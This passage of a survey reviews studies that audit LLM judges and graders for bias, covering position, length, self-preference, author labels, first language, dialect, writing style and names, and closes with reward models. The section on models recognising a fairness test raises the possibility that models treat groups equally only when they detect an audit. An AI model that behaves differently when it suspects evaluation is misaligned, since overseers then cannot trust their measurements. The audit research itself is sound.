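When the two answers swapped places, Qwen2.5-14B picked the same position both times on 32 of the 60 pairs and the same answer on 27. The same-position picks are clear evidence of position bias, because only the order of the answers changed. The same-answer picks are harder to interpret, because one answer may have been better in a way the list of requirements didn't cover.

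Equal quality is easier to prove for computer programs. The researchers wrote 96 pairs of programs that looked different but gave the same output for every permitted input. Three judges declared a tie on every pair in both orders. The results reported for Qwen3.8 and GPT-OSS show that they also picked a correct program over a faulty one at least 95% of the time. However, the programs were simple, and the researchers told the judges to ignore style and length.

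A judge that always declares a tie would pass every test that uses equally good answers, so an auditor also needs pairs in which one answer is better. The stricter instruction reduced how often Qwen2.5-32B picked a winner between equally good answers from 25.8% to zero, but it also reduced how often the model identified the answer that met one more requirement, from 94% to 50%.

### Length

Comparing long answers with short ones is harder because length may be part of quality. For example, an answer about a leaking tap is both longer and better if it explains how to turn off the water.

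AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each chatbot's answers with a baseline model's, became the standard example. As *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts, Dubois and colleagues proposed a length-controlled version in 2024, after finding that GPT-4 tended to favor longer answers of comparable quality. The correction uses a regression, which in simplified form is

logit P(chatbot wins) = a + b × (difference in length)

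where a is the chatbot's advantage at equal length. The length-controlled win rate keeps a and drops the second term. Suppose a chatbot wins 70% of comparisons, or 0.85 logits, with answers that are 100 words longer than the baseline's on average. If b is 0.4 logits per 100 words, its advantage at equal length is 0.45 logits, or a win rate of 61%.

The correction treats the whole 0.4 as bias. The 61% figure is fairer if the extra words are padding, but if they explain how to turn off the water, the correction penalises the chatbot for useful advice. We can't tell from the verdicts which is the case. The simplified regression also assumes that an extra 100 words has the same effect on every question, and it has to extrapolate if a chatbot almost never writes answers as short as the baseline's.

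The corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. This supports using the correction to predict votes, but it doesn't show that length is irrelevant to quality, and voters may have their own preferences about length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes a 2024 analysis that concluded longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Other work it covers found that GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong, which is much better evidence of a fault.

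Editing the answers avoids the regression's main assumption. A paper by Soumik, also called *Judging the Judges* (2026), had five judges compare short answers with padded versions of them, and complete answers with cut-down versions.

Three judges preferred the padded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. The same three picked the complete answer over the cut-down one 88% to 100% of the time, so they rewarded real content as well as padding. A Claude model leaned slightly against padding (−0.12) and picked the complete answer 96% of the time. Some judges, but not all, therefore still prefer longer answers in a fair comparison, provided that the padding really added nothing.

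### Do judges like length more than people do?

A different question is whether judges give length more weight than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, built a statistical framework called Bridge to answer it for many features at once. In effect, it matches answers on people's preferences:

judge's score = β × (people's preference) + γ₁ × (length) + γ₂ × (bold text) + …

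If γ is zero for a feature, the judge weights it as people do, apart from the overall stretch β. A positive γ means the judge favors the feature more than people do, and a negative γ means it favors the feature less.

People's underlying preference isn't observed, so the method estimates the coefficients indirectly. It first finds the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the judge's output probabilities or by asking it 50 times, and turns these probabilities into a single score on a logit scale. It then predicts the human ratings from that score and the features, and rearranges the result to get β and each γ. Dividing a γ by its standard error gives a formal test. The researchers test many features, so they adjust the p-values with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that remains valid when the tests are correlated.

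They started with 47 features and merged the closely correlated ones. They tested six judges on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and about 2,780 answers from BigGen Bench, a benchmark with detailed rubrics. Length had a negative γ for every judge on both datasets, from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, the judges also gave less weight than people to creative, engaging answers and more weight to bold text. None of the differences was significant for technical questions alone, but that sample was smaller.

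Maia Polo and colleagues conclude that judges favor brevity relative to people, and they found the same pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge. A judge can still prefer longer answers, as the case for length control assumes, if people prefer them even more. Removing the judge's preference for length would then move its verdicts further from people's.

The negative γ has another possible explanation, which is a form of regression to the mean. The equation has no term for a judge's idiosyncratic opinions about particular answers. Suppose people's preference is the sum of length and some other quality, which are unrelated and vary equally. A judge's score is people's preference plus an unrelated error that also varies by the same amount. This judge gives length exactly the weight that people do. But because its score is an imperfect guide to people's preference, the best prediction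 uses length as well:

people's preference = 0.5 × (judge's score) + 0.5 × (length)

Rearranging gives a β of 2 and a γ of −1 for length, so under Bridge the judge would appear to undervalue length. Running the judge 50 times doesn't help, because its error on each answer is stable across runs.

The researchers checked that Bridge recovers a bias they had added. In that check the same model supplied both the "human" ratings and the judge's scores, so there was little disagreement of this kind. They also warn that the estimates should be treated with caution when Bridge's statistical model is wrong. Bridge's result is therefore good evidence that adding credit for length helps to predict human ratings, but weaker evidence that the judges themselves undervalue length.

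### A judge's own family

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and Awuni and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison. Judges in their study compared answers from their own model family with answers from other families, though no model judged its own answers. Each comparison is worth one point, which is split equally if swapping the order of the answers changes the winner. The usual measure is the average share of points a judge gives its own family minus the share it gives the other families. The corrected measure instead subtracts the share that the other three judges give the judge's family for the same answers.

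| Family | Share from its own judge | Share from the other judges | Usual measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

On the usual measure, Qwen's judge looks strongly biased and Yi's looks fair. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest. If b is the strength of a family's answers and γ is the extra support from its own judge, both measured from the average, then

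usual measure = 4/3 × (b + γ)

corrected measure = 4/3 × γ

The usual measure of self-preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the answers, so it mostly measured impact, meaning real differences in quality. After the correction, all four model families still got more support from their own judge, by 6.7 points on average.

Awuni and colleagues then added controls for quality, style and length to a regression, and the effect hardly changed. The corrected measure shows only that judges differ, not which of them is right, so Qwen's judge might have noticed real strengths in Qwen's answers that the others missed. They also had two researchers compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the 248 comparisons where the two agreed and all four judges had usable results, the family effect was 0.370 logits before controlling for the human verdict and 0.382 after. The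 human verdicts therefore give no sign that Qwen's judge was noticing real strengths, but this is a rough check because the two researchers agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons they labelled.

Familiarity may explain part of judges' preference for their own family's answers. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in those answers as to the words in other answers. Adding this measure to the regression reduced the family effect from 0.299 to 0.116 logits. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more likely to be preferred.

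The size of the effect is uncertain. Position bias hides some of it, because a pair counts as a draw when swapping the order changes the winner. Among the pairs where the winner stayed the same, the family effect was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected group in which Qwen's more stable judge is overrepresented. Leaving out Qwen's judge lowers the overall effect from 6.7 to 3.7 points. All four families are also old, so the numbers may not apply to current judges.

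Even so, a few points can matter. In a May 2026 list of AlpacaEval's top ten chatbots, neighbors were typically about one percentage point apart. The two measures aren't the same, but the comparison suggests that a ranking could depend on the choice of judge.

### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The elements were already written, so a judge couldn't recognise its own selections by their writing style, although each model did tend to choose certain elements.

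Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The gaps ranged from +1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B. Much of this was impact, meaning a real difference in quality between the selections. For instance, nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the highest.

After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the researchers estimated that judges preferred their own work by an average of 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. They calculated that interval by assuming that every judge has the same self-preference. When they let self-preference differ between judges, the estimate stayed at 0.18 but the interval widened to include zero (−0.08 to 0.44), so the average effect was no longer significant.

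This is because the study has thousands of ratings but only ten judges. Self-preference varied between judges with a standard deviation of about 0.41 points, so an average over ten judges has a standard error of about 0.41/√10, or 0.13, however many selections each judge rates.

Chae and colleagues say that self-preference disappears in this test. A more cautious reading is that judges in general share no clear preference. With a standard deviation of 0.41, some judges could favor their own selections by half a point while others mark them down. Anyone who uses a particular judge therefore needs the estimate for that judge rather than the average.

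Labels had a much clearer effect. The researchers showed judges the same selections again, labeled, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while the true source made almost no difference (0.02 points).

The published model for this experiment again assumes the same effect in every judge, but the judges' separate results show that the average effect is far from zero even without this assumption. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, so their average has a standard error of about 0.05.

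Six judges raised their scores for the "own" label and lowered them for the "other" label, compared with no label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed only the increase for "own", and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease for "other". Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores with either label.

A second test used research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. Subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct this. Hiding the author is simpler, but this is hard in some systems, such as those in which a model knowingly revises its own draft.

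### Human and machine reviews of the same papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* uses real peer reviews to test whether LLM-assisted reviews favor LLM-assisted papers. It covers more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences and uses word frequencies to detect LLM assistance.

At the ICLR conference in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than human reviews, and the gap was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers than for other papers. Adjusting for the papers' subject area barely changed this apparent favoritism (0.376 points), but comparing the two kinds of review on the same papers reduced it to 0.096 points, and the evidence for this remaining difference is weak.

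Most of the original gap arose because the groups of papers differed in quality. LLM-assisted reviews scored weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored stronger papers about the same. Weak papers were also more likely to be LLM-assisted. The share was 6.2% among papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or below, compared with 2.2% among those rated 8 or above. Leniency towards weak papers can therefore look like favoritism, as compressed essay scores can.

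Comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't completely remove this problem. Suppose a reviewer gives every paper a 6.5 without reading it. Human reviews averaged 4.15 for LLM-assisted papers and 5.12 for the others, so this reviewer's scores would be 2.35 points above the human average for the first group and 1.38 above it for the second. The 0.97-point difference would look like favoritism toward LLM-assisted papers.

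The researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, and at ICLR 2025 it appeared to favor LLM-assisted papers by 0.63 points. The difference nearly disappeared (−0.04) among accepted papers, where humans rated LLM-assisted and other papers similarly.

To deal with this, the researchers also compared reviews of the same papers within four levels of quality, and found no significant favoritism at any level. But the middle two levels had only about 65 LLM-assisted papers each, and regressions comparing different papers still showed an effect of about 0.5 points at those levels. The evidence is against a large general preference for LLM-assisted papers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, or one limited to papers of middling quality.

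### Limiting the effect of a measured bias

Auditors can't remove every bias they find. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, propose a guaranteed limit on its effect instead. The auditor makes an irrelevant change to an answer, such as new formatting, and measures how far the judge's scores move. After repeating this many times, the auditor takes the root-mean-square change, Δ. The method then pulls all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. The result satisfies

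P(change in scores > τ) ≤ δ

where τ is the largest change the auditor will tolerate and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The standard version of the method requires τ to be larger than Δ × √(2/δ). With a tolerance of 0.5 and a δ of 0.01, the root-mean-square change has to be below about 0.035 points after the scores have been pulled together.

The guarantee covers one fixed set of answers and the kinds of change that the auditor measured. It extends to unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than the measured ones. It also assumes that Δ is known exactly, but in practice the auditor estimates it from a limited number of changes. The experiments tested formatting and how closely a judge's overall verdict follows its own rubric scores, but not position, length or self-preference. Across four judges, the new scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99.

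A high correlation isn't evidence that the ranking has become fairer, because the method would also preserve a biased ranking. Pulling scores together shrinks real differences as well as biased ones. Suppose one chatbot's answers are 0.3 points better than another's, but the judge gives the second chatbot 0.5 extra points for its formatting, so the worse chatbot leads by 0.2. If the method moves every score to a tenth of its original distance from the center, the formatting bonus falls to 0.05 points, the real difference falls to 0.03, and the worse chatbot still leads. The added noise will sometimes reverse the order, but only by chance.

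Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover whether the scores are accurate. It can still be useful when a decision depends on the size of a score, such as when a company replaces its chatbot only if a new one scores at least half a point higher. To correct the ranking itself, an auditor has to estimate how much the judge adds for formatting and subtract that amount from the scores of the answers that benefit.

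## Do judges score equally good work by different people differently?

An auditor can collect real work by different groups and compare the judge's scores for pieces that experts scored equally. The auditor can also change only the writer's name, dialect or style in one piece and have the judge score it again, which researchers can rarely do with a human examiner. Edited copies match more closely than real work does, but they test only the features that somebody thought to change and miss the other differences between the groups' writing that real work contains.

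### First languages and TOEFL essays

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a version of Gemma 3 27B score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The writers had 11 different first languages, with 1,100 essays for each language. The model had learned to score from 480 other essays on two different topics.

The public data doesn't include the human raters' exact scores, only whether each essay was low (1 to 2 points out of 5), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5), so Gayed compared the model's scores within each band. The offsets in the table are in standard deviations, and a positive offset means the model scored a group's essays above the average for their band.

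| First language | Offset within bands | Share of essays in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

Gayed doesn't say how large an offset must be to count as bias. Maeda and Lu call a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two matched groups large, and Gayed's German and Korean writers are 0.89 apart. The comparison is rough because Gayed divides by the spread of scores within a band, which is smaller than the overall spread.

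The model's overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, with 76.5% of German speakers' essays and 79.1% of Japanese speakers' essays put in the right band, but it tended to place German speakers' essays a band too high and Japanese speakers' essays a band too low. It correctly placed 64% of the German speakers' medium essays and 92% of the Japanese speakers'. For high essays, the figures were 86% and 52%.

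The offsets may still reflect real differences in quality. A band covers a wide range, and a group with many strong writers will probably have better essays within each band too. The table's two columns correlate at 0.94, which such imperfect matching would produce. Random error in the human scores has the same effect.

By a rough calculation, imperfect matching could explain about half of the model's score gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. The calculation assumes that quality follows a bell curve in each group and that 80% of the variance in the human scores reflects real quality. The shares of essays in each band then imply that essays by speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) are better on average than essays in the same band by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The expected difference is about 0.11 points in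 the low band, 0.17 in the medium band and 0.25 in the high band, while the model's actual gaps were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30. Gayed acknowledges that the data can't separate real quality from bias, and that doing so would require the raters' exact scores or a second rating of some essays.

Gayed tested whether the model favored languages that were common in its training essays and found no evidence that it did. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays (56 and 52), but their offsets have opposite signs.

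In an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which Gayed describes, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 880 essays from the same collection. It gave all four language groups higher scores than human raters did, with the largest difference for German speakers (0.29 standard deviations). Its scores met ETS's reliability thresholds only for Spanish speakers. The two models' results for German speakers agree, but both studies rely on the same human scores, so an error in those scores could affect both.

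Other studies have mixed results. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no bias by language, gender or task when models scored essays from a French certification exam on which human raters agreed strongly. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that a trained scorer marked strong second-language essays too low. Retraining raised the scores of 214 such essays, which had unusually long sentences and many subordinate clauses. The original scorer had apparently treated complex sentences as errors.

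Closer matching would help, but there may not be enough work to match. In a collection of short science answers described in *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a median of only 3.76% of English learners' answers got the top score. Among typical questions with about 200 answers from English learners, roughly 60% had ten or fewer top-scoring answers. With so few, an auditor could hardly tell whether a judge marks down the best English learners.

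### Sound physics in weak language

Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, compared answers that showed the same understanding of physics but differed in level of language. They used 116 short answers in which 14- and 15-year-olds in Hamburg explained why an astronaut can't hear a colleague shouting in space until their helmets touch. An expert had scored each answer from 0 to 2 for physics and, separately, from 0 to 4 for vocabulary and sentence structure. Spelling didn't count.

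The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini score the physics ten times each and told them to ignore the quality of the language. Nine smaller classifiers, trained on the experts' scores, each scored it once. The researchers then estimated how the odds of scoring an explanation too low changed with its language, holding the expert's physics score constant.

For each point of weaker language, the odds of marking an explanation too low were 2.44 times as high with GPT-4.1 (p = 0.007) and 2.29 times as high with GPT-5-mini (p = 0.053). Suppose a judge marks 10% of well-written explanations too low and otherwise agrees with the expert. With GPT-4.1's ratio, it would mark 21% too low if the language were one point weaker and 40% if it were two points weaker. Better language didn't make either model more likely to score the physics too high.

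The difference was in the same direction for all nine classifiers, with ratios from 1.3 to 3.9, but only four of those results were statistically significant. This agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because every classifier scored the same 116 texts and the researchers compared them all with the same expert scores. The estimates are also imprecise. For example, GPT-4.1's ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7.

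The matching has the same weakness as in the TOEFL study. Three levels are a coarse measure of understanding, and better-written explanations also tended to contain better physics (a correlation of 0.50). Among explanations that got a 1, the badly written ones may therefore have contained slightly worse physics. The result is still plausible because earlier studies found that physics teachers also let language affect their marks for content. If they do, having a teacher check the judge's scores won't necessarily remove the bias.

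### Can a judge tell who wrote an essay?

A judge can treat groups differently without seeing a name if the writing reveals the writer's background. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 5,592 essays by American pupils, 561 of them by non-native English speakers. The model guessed the writer's first-language background in one session and scored the essay from 1 to 6 in another.

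GPT-4o guessed the writer's language for almost every essay, and about 82% of those guesses were right. It guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays, and its scores differed little by gender.

GPT-4o's scoring errors were on average 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it had correctly identified the writer's language background, and 0.04 points smaller when it hadn't. In a regression on all six essay topics, the extra error for non-native writers whom the model had identified was 0.502 points (standard error 0.074). The pattern reversed on one topic, and two-thirds of the non-native writers' essays were on another.

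The 0.21 difference measures the size of GPT-4o's errors, not their direction, so it doesn't show that the model marks writers down because it recognises them as non-native. The essays it identified as non-native probably also contained more mistakes and may have been weaker, and judges often score weak work less accurately. Because the guessing and the scoring took place in separate sessions, we also don't know whether the model guessed while scoring. Scoring an edited copy of the same essay avoids at least the problem of comparing different writers.

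### The same answer in a different style

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026), the researchers wrote answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made three altered versions of every answer. One had grammar and spelling mistakes, one used informal language, and one imitated non-native phrasing, such as "2x is becoming 8". Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored all the versions from 1 to 10, with instructions not to penalise grammar, style or informal language.

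| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All six penalties are statistically significant. Llama's penalty for informal language was also consistent across essays, with a standard deviation of only about 0.45 points, so nearly every essay lost between one and three points.

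Only one of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant. Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on style when an answer has no clear right or wrong. However, both models gave most mathematics answers nearly full marks, so a ceiling effect may hide small penalties.

The essay results depend on whether the altered essays were as good as the originals. The researchers wrote and edited the answers, and no independent graders checked them. A slangy argument may be less precise, and some teachers would count a formal style as part of essay writing. But the instructions excluded style from grading, so both models at least failed to follow them.

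### Dialects and languages side by side

Sociolinguists have long used a *matched-guise* test, in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers' character. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, adapted the test for models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and crowd workers' translations of them into standard American English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression.

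The models associated the African American English versions with more negative traits. The gap was larger when a model saw both versions together than when it rated them separately, and larger still when the prompt named the dialects. Side-by-side comparison didn't consistently widen the gap in other versions of Llama. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same scores narrowed the gap on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but didn't reliably narrow it in side-by-side comparison.

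These ratings are of traits, not work, so we can't infer from the size of the differences how many marks a pupil would lose. The pairs are also imperfectly matched, because one version was a spontaneous tweet and the other was a translation, perhaps written with more care. This could explain some of the difference in ratings of sophistication, but it is less likely to explain the difference in ratings of aggression.

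Translation offers a better match when the answers are factual. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 11,478 multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in a different language, with instructions not to consider the language.

This design separates skill from preference. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when that answer is in English and 70% when it is in Swahili. The average, 80%, measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and the 20-point difference measures its preference for English. A judge with the same skill and no preference would score 80% in both languages.

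When the question was in English, most judges preferred the English answer. When it was in the other language, preferences varied by judge. Aya-Expanse 32B still preferred English almost every time, while M-Prometheus 14B preferred the other language. The judges' familiarity with the text explained only part of these preferences. Language still affected the choice between equally familiar answers, particularly for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Unlike the other judges, GPT-5.1 was tested with the answers in only one order, so position bias may have affected its results.

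### Changing only the name

The simplest test is to change only the name on a piece of work, which shouldn't affect its quality. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an early, similar test by Warr, who showed ChatGPT 3.5 the same piece of school writing with different descriptions of the pupil. The scores changed with the pupil's race, family background and school.

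Some later studies that used names found that models favored women and ethnic minorities, and others found the reverse, sometimes for the same model. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the form of the question explains part of the disagreement. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and combined them with names that signal race and gender to make 600 versions. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time, ranked several together, and divided $10,000 among the applicants.

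When the models rated appeals from 1 to 5, they gave those with Black names an average of 0.09 points more than those with white names, equivalent to one extra point for about one appeal in 11. Appeals with Hispanic and Asian names also scored slightly higher than those with white names. When the models ranked the appeals, however, those with Asian names came 0.067 places lower than those with white names, and those with Black names showed no clear difference. The same models could therefore appear to favor or penalize Asian applicants, depending on whether they were asked to rate or rank the appeals.

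When dividing money, nearly all the models gave equal shares if the appeals differed only in the name. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each person a different story and balancing the stories across groups over all the prompts. The average gap between white and other names rose from $36 to $121. But that average ignores the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences can't cancel out. Because different stories lead to different amounts, even a model unaffected by names would show some gap. Lukk's design has no placebo groups to show how large that gap would be.

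### A larger test in hiring, lending and triage

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs elsewhere. The test used 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The main material was 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, each under 40 different names. The models rated each one from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked sets of four, with ties allowed.

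The study didn't find the reversal, and none of its 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The direct test of the reversal in hiring gave a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, so this result alone couldn't rule out a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported.

The rating results are more precise. Job applications with Black names got 0.047 points more than those with white names (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.09. The study also included an equivalence test of whether the data exclude an effect as large as 0.09, a limit fixed in advance. The data excluded any effect above 0.084.

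A small advantage in ratings therefore remains plausible. In lending, the estimate was 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. Its p-value was about 0.002, just above the limit of 0.0014 for the smallest of 36 p-values. In medical triage, the difference was close to zero (0.003). When two models could reason before rating job applications, their combined advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

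Hiring is the only area where the study can rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found. The study added 12,000 ranked hiring applications after the first results were known, and the final difference between Black and white names was 0.008 places. The data rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places, which is below Lukk's 0.067. The other tests could reliably detect only penalties of at least about 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

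To check that the method could find bias, the researchers added artificial differences to the triage rankings. They estimated an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for added differences of 0.10 and 0.05, which are close to the sizes in dispute, were about right but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049 standard deviations. The gap between these effects could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that order matters more than names. An auditor who always listed white names first could still mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

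Even a test meant to change only names can end up comparing work of unequal quality. Rewording the instructions seemed to change the models' racial bias only because the schedule had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker job applications. With the original instructions, the applications that would get Black names averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those that would get white names.

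### When the model recognises the test

Models might treat groups equally only because they recognise a test for bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* tested this by showing each model a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of answers every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they said something similar 89% of the time.

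The list made this answer more likely, though. The researchers also made placebo sets, in which the applications differed in quality and all the names came from the same group. The models chose the fairness answer for 74% of these sets, but mentioned fairness in their own words for only 5%. For disguised tests of race, the figures were 70% and 2%. When applications were shown one at a time, the models never mentioned fairness in their own words. The disguise therefore seems to work, and the small differences in ratings are probably not due to the models suspecting a test. However, a model's later account of a request may differ from what affected its answer at the time.

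The models may also have treated applicants equally in undisguised tests simply because the applications were almost identical. They tied every set that differed only in names signalling race, but they also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. Lukk had suggested that equal shares were specific to race and gender, because models rarely gave equal shares when the appeals differed in the cause of the person's need. A hobby is a better comparison because, unlike the cause of someone's need, it isn't relevant to the decision. However, models described the hobby sets as tests of bias just as often as the race sets, so the study can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of reading four otherwise identical applications.

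In either case, such ties are weak evidence of how a judge will treat real applications, which are never identical. An auditor learns more by having the judge rate applications one at a time, or by disguising the test and including placebo groups.

A judge that shows little bias in response to names may also have other biases. Names are a weak signal of race or gender. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), giving only a pupil's name had smaller and less consistent effects on essay feedback than stating the pupil's race or gender. A judge could ignore names completely and still give lower scores to the way a group tends to write, and the studies of writing style suggest that this is the larger risk.

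### When does language count?

Whether a penalty for language is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. The TOEFL measures English, so a judge should take off marks for grammatical errors. The judge is biased only if it scores equally good English differently because of the writer's first language. In the physics task, the score was meant to reflect understanding alone, so a penalty for language would be a bias. The answer is less clear for school essays, because some rubrics reward a formal style and others assess only the argument.

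Even in physics, language and understanding aren't fully separable. A pupil who writes that the helmets "pass it on" may understand that solids carry sound, or may be guessing. Precise vocabulary is evidence of understanding, and the expert's language score in the Hamburg study included it. A judge may be right to give a vague answer a lower score, but it's wrong to score the same idea lower because the sentence is awkward.

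A teacher can put language and content on separate lines of the rubric. An auditor can then edit the language and check whether the judge's content score changes. People who don't know which version is the original should also score the content of both. If their scores stay the same and the judge's fall, the judge is penalising language in the content score.

### A proposed routine check

*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges with Matched-Pair Red-Team* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a design that combines both kinds of evidence, but reports no results. The judge scores learners' work without access to any record of their group. A separate program then adds the group labels, matches the work on human scores, and puts any difference into class A, B or C, as ETS does for exam questions. The design also uses pairs of answers that show the same competence in different dialects or styles, to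 check that the judge doesn't score one version much lower. It doesn't allow anyone to approve the judge using artificial data alone.

Withholding the group labels prevents the judge from using them directly, but GPT-4o could often infer a writer's language background from the essay. Matching on human scores would hide any bias the judge shares with the human raters. The paired answers could reveal that bias if they are equally good. The classes cover only differences that disadvantage the protected group, so a judge that gives that group extra marks could pass the check.

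## Can reward models be tested in the same way?

Only some of the methods work for reward models. A reward model gives each response a single number, without separate scores for rubric items, and the usual training method leaves part of that number arbitrary.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt (the user's request), using the *Bradley-Terry model*. If responses a and b have rewards r_a and r_b, the chance that a person prefers a is

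P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

This is the Rasch formula with the second response in place of the item. If two recipes have rewards of 1.8 and 0.4, the difference is 1.4, so the first should win about 80% of the time. Training minimises a loss, which for each pair is −ln(P), where P is the predicted probability of the response the person chose. In this example, the loss is 0.22 if the person chose the first recipe and 1.62 if they chose the second.

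Adding 5 to both rewards gives 6.8 and 5.4. The difference is still 1.4, so the loss is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The training data therefore do not show whether a recipe with a reward of 1.8 is a better reply than advice about a leaking tap with a reward of 0.9.

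One network computes all the rewards, so the constants aren't random, but they can differ a lot even between similar prompts. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) had a chatbot complete polite refusals that began "Thank you for your", followed by various nouns. A current reward model gave rewards on a different scale for each noun, so the study standardised the rewards separately for each prompt.

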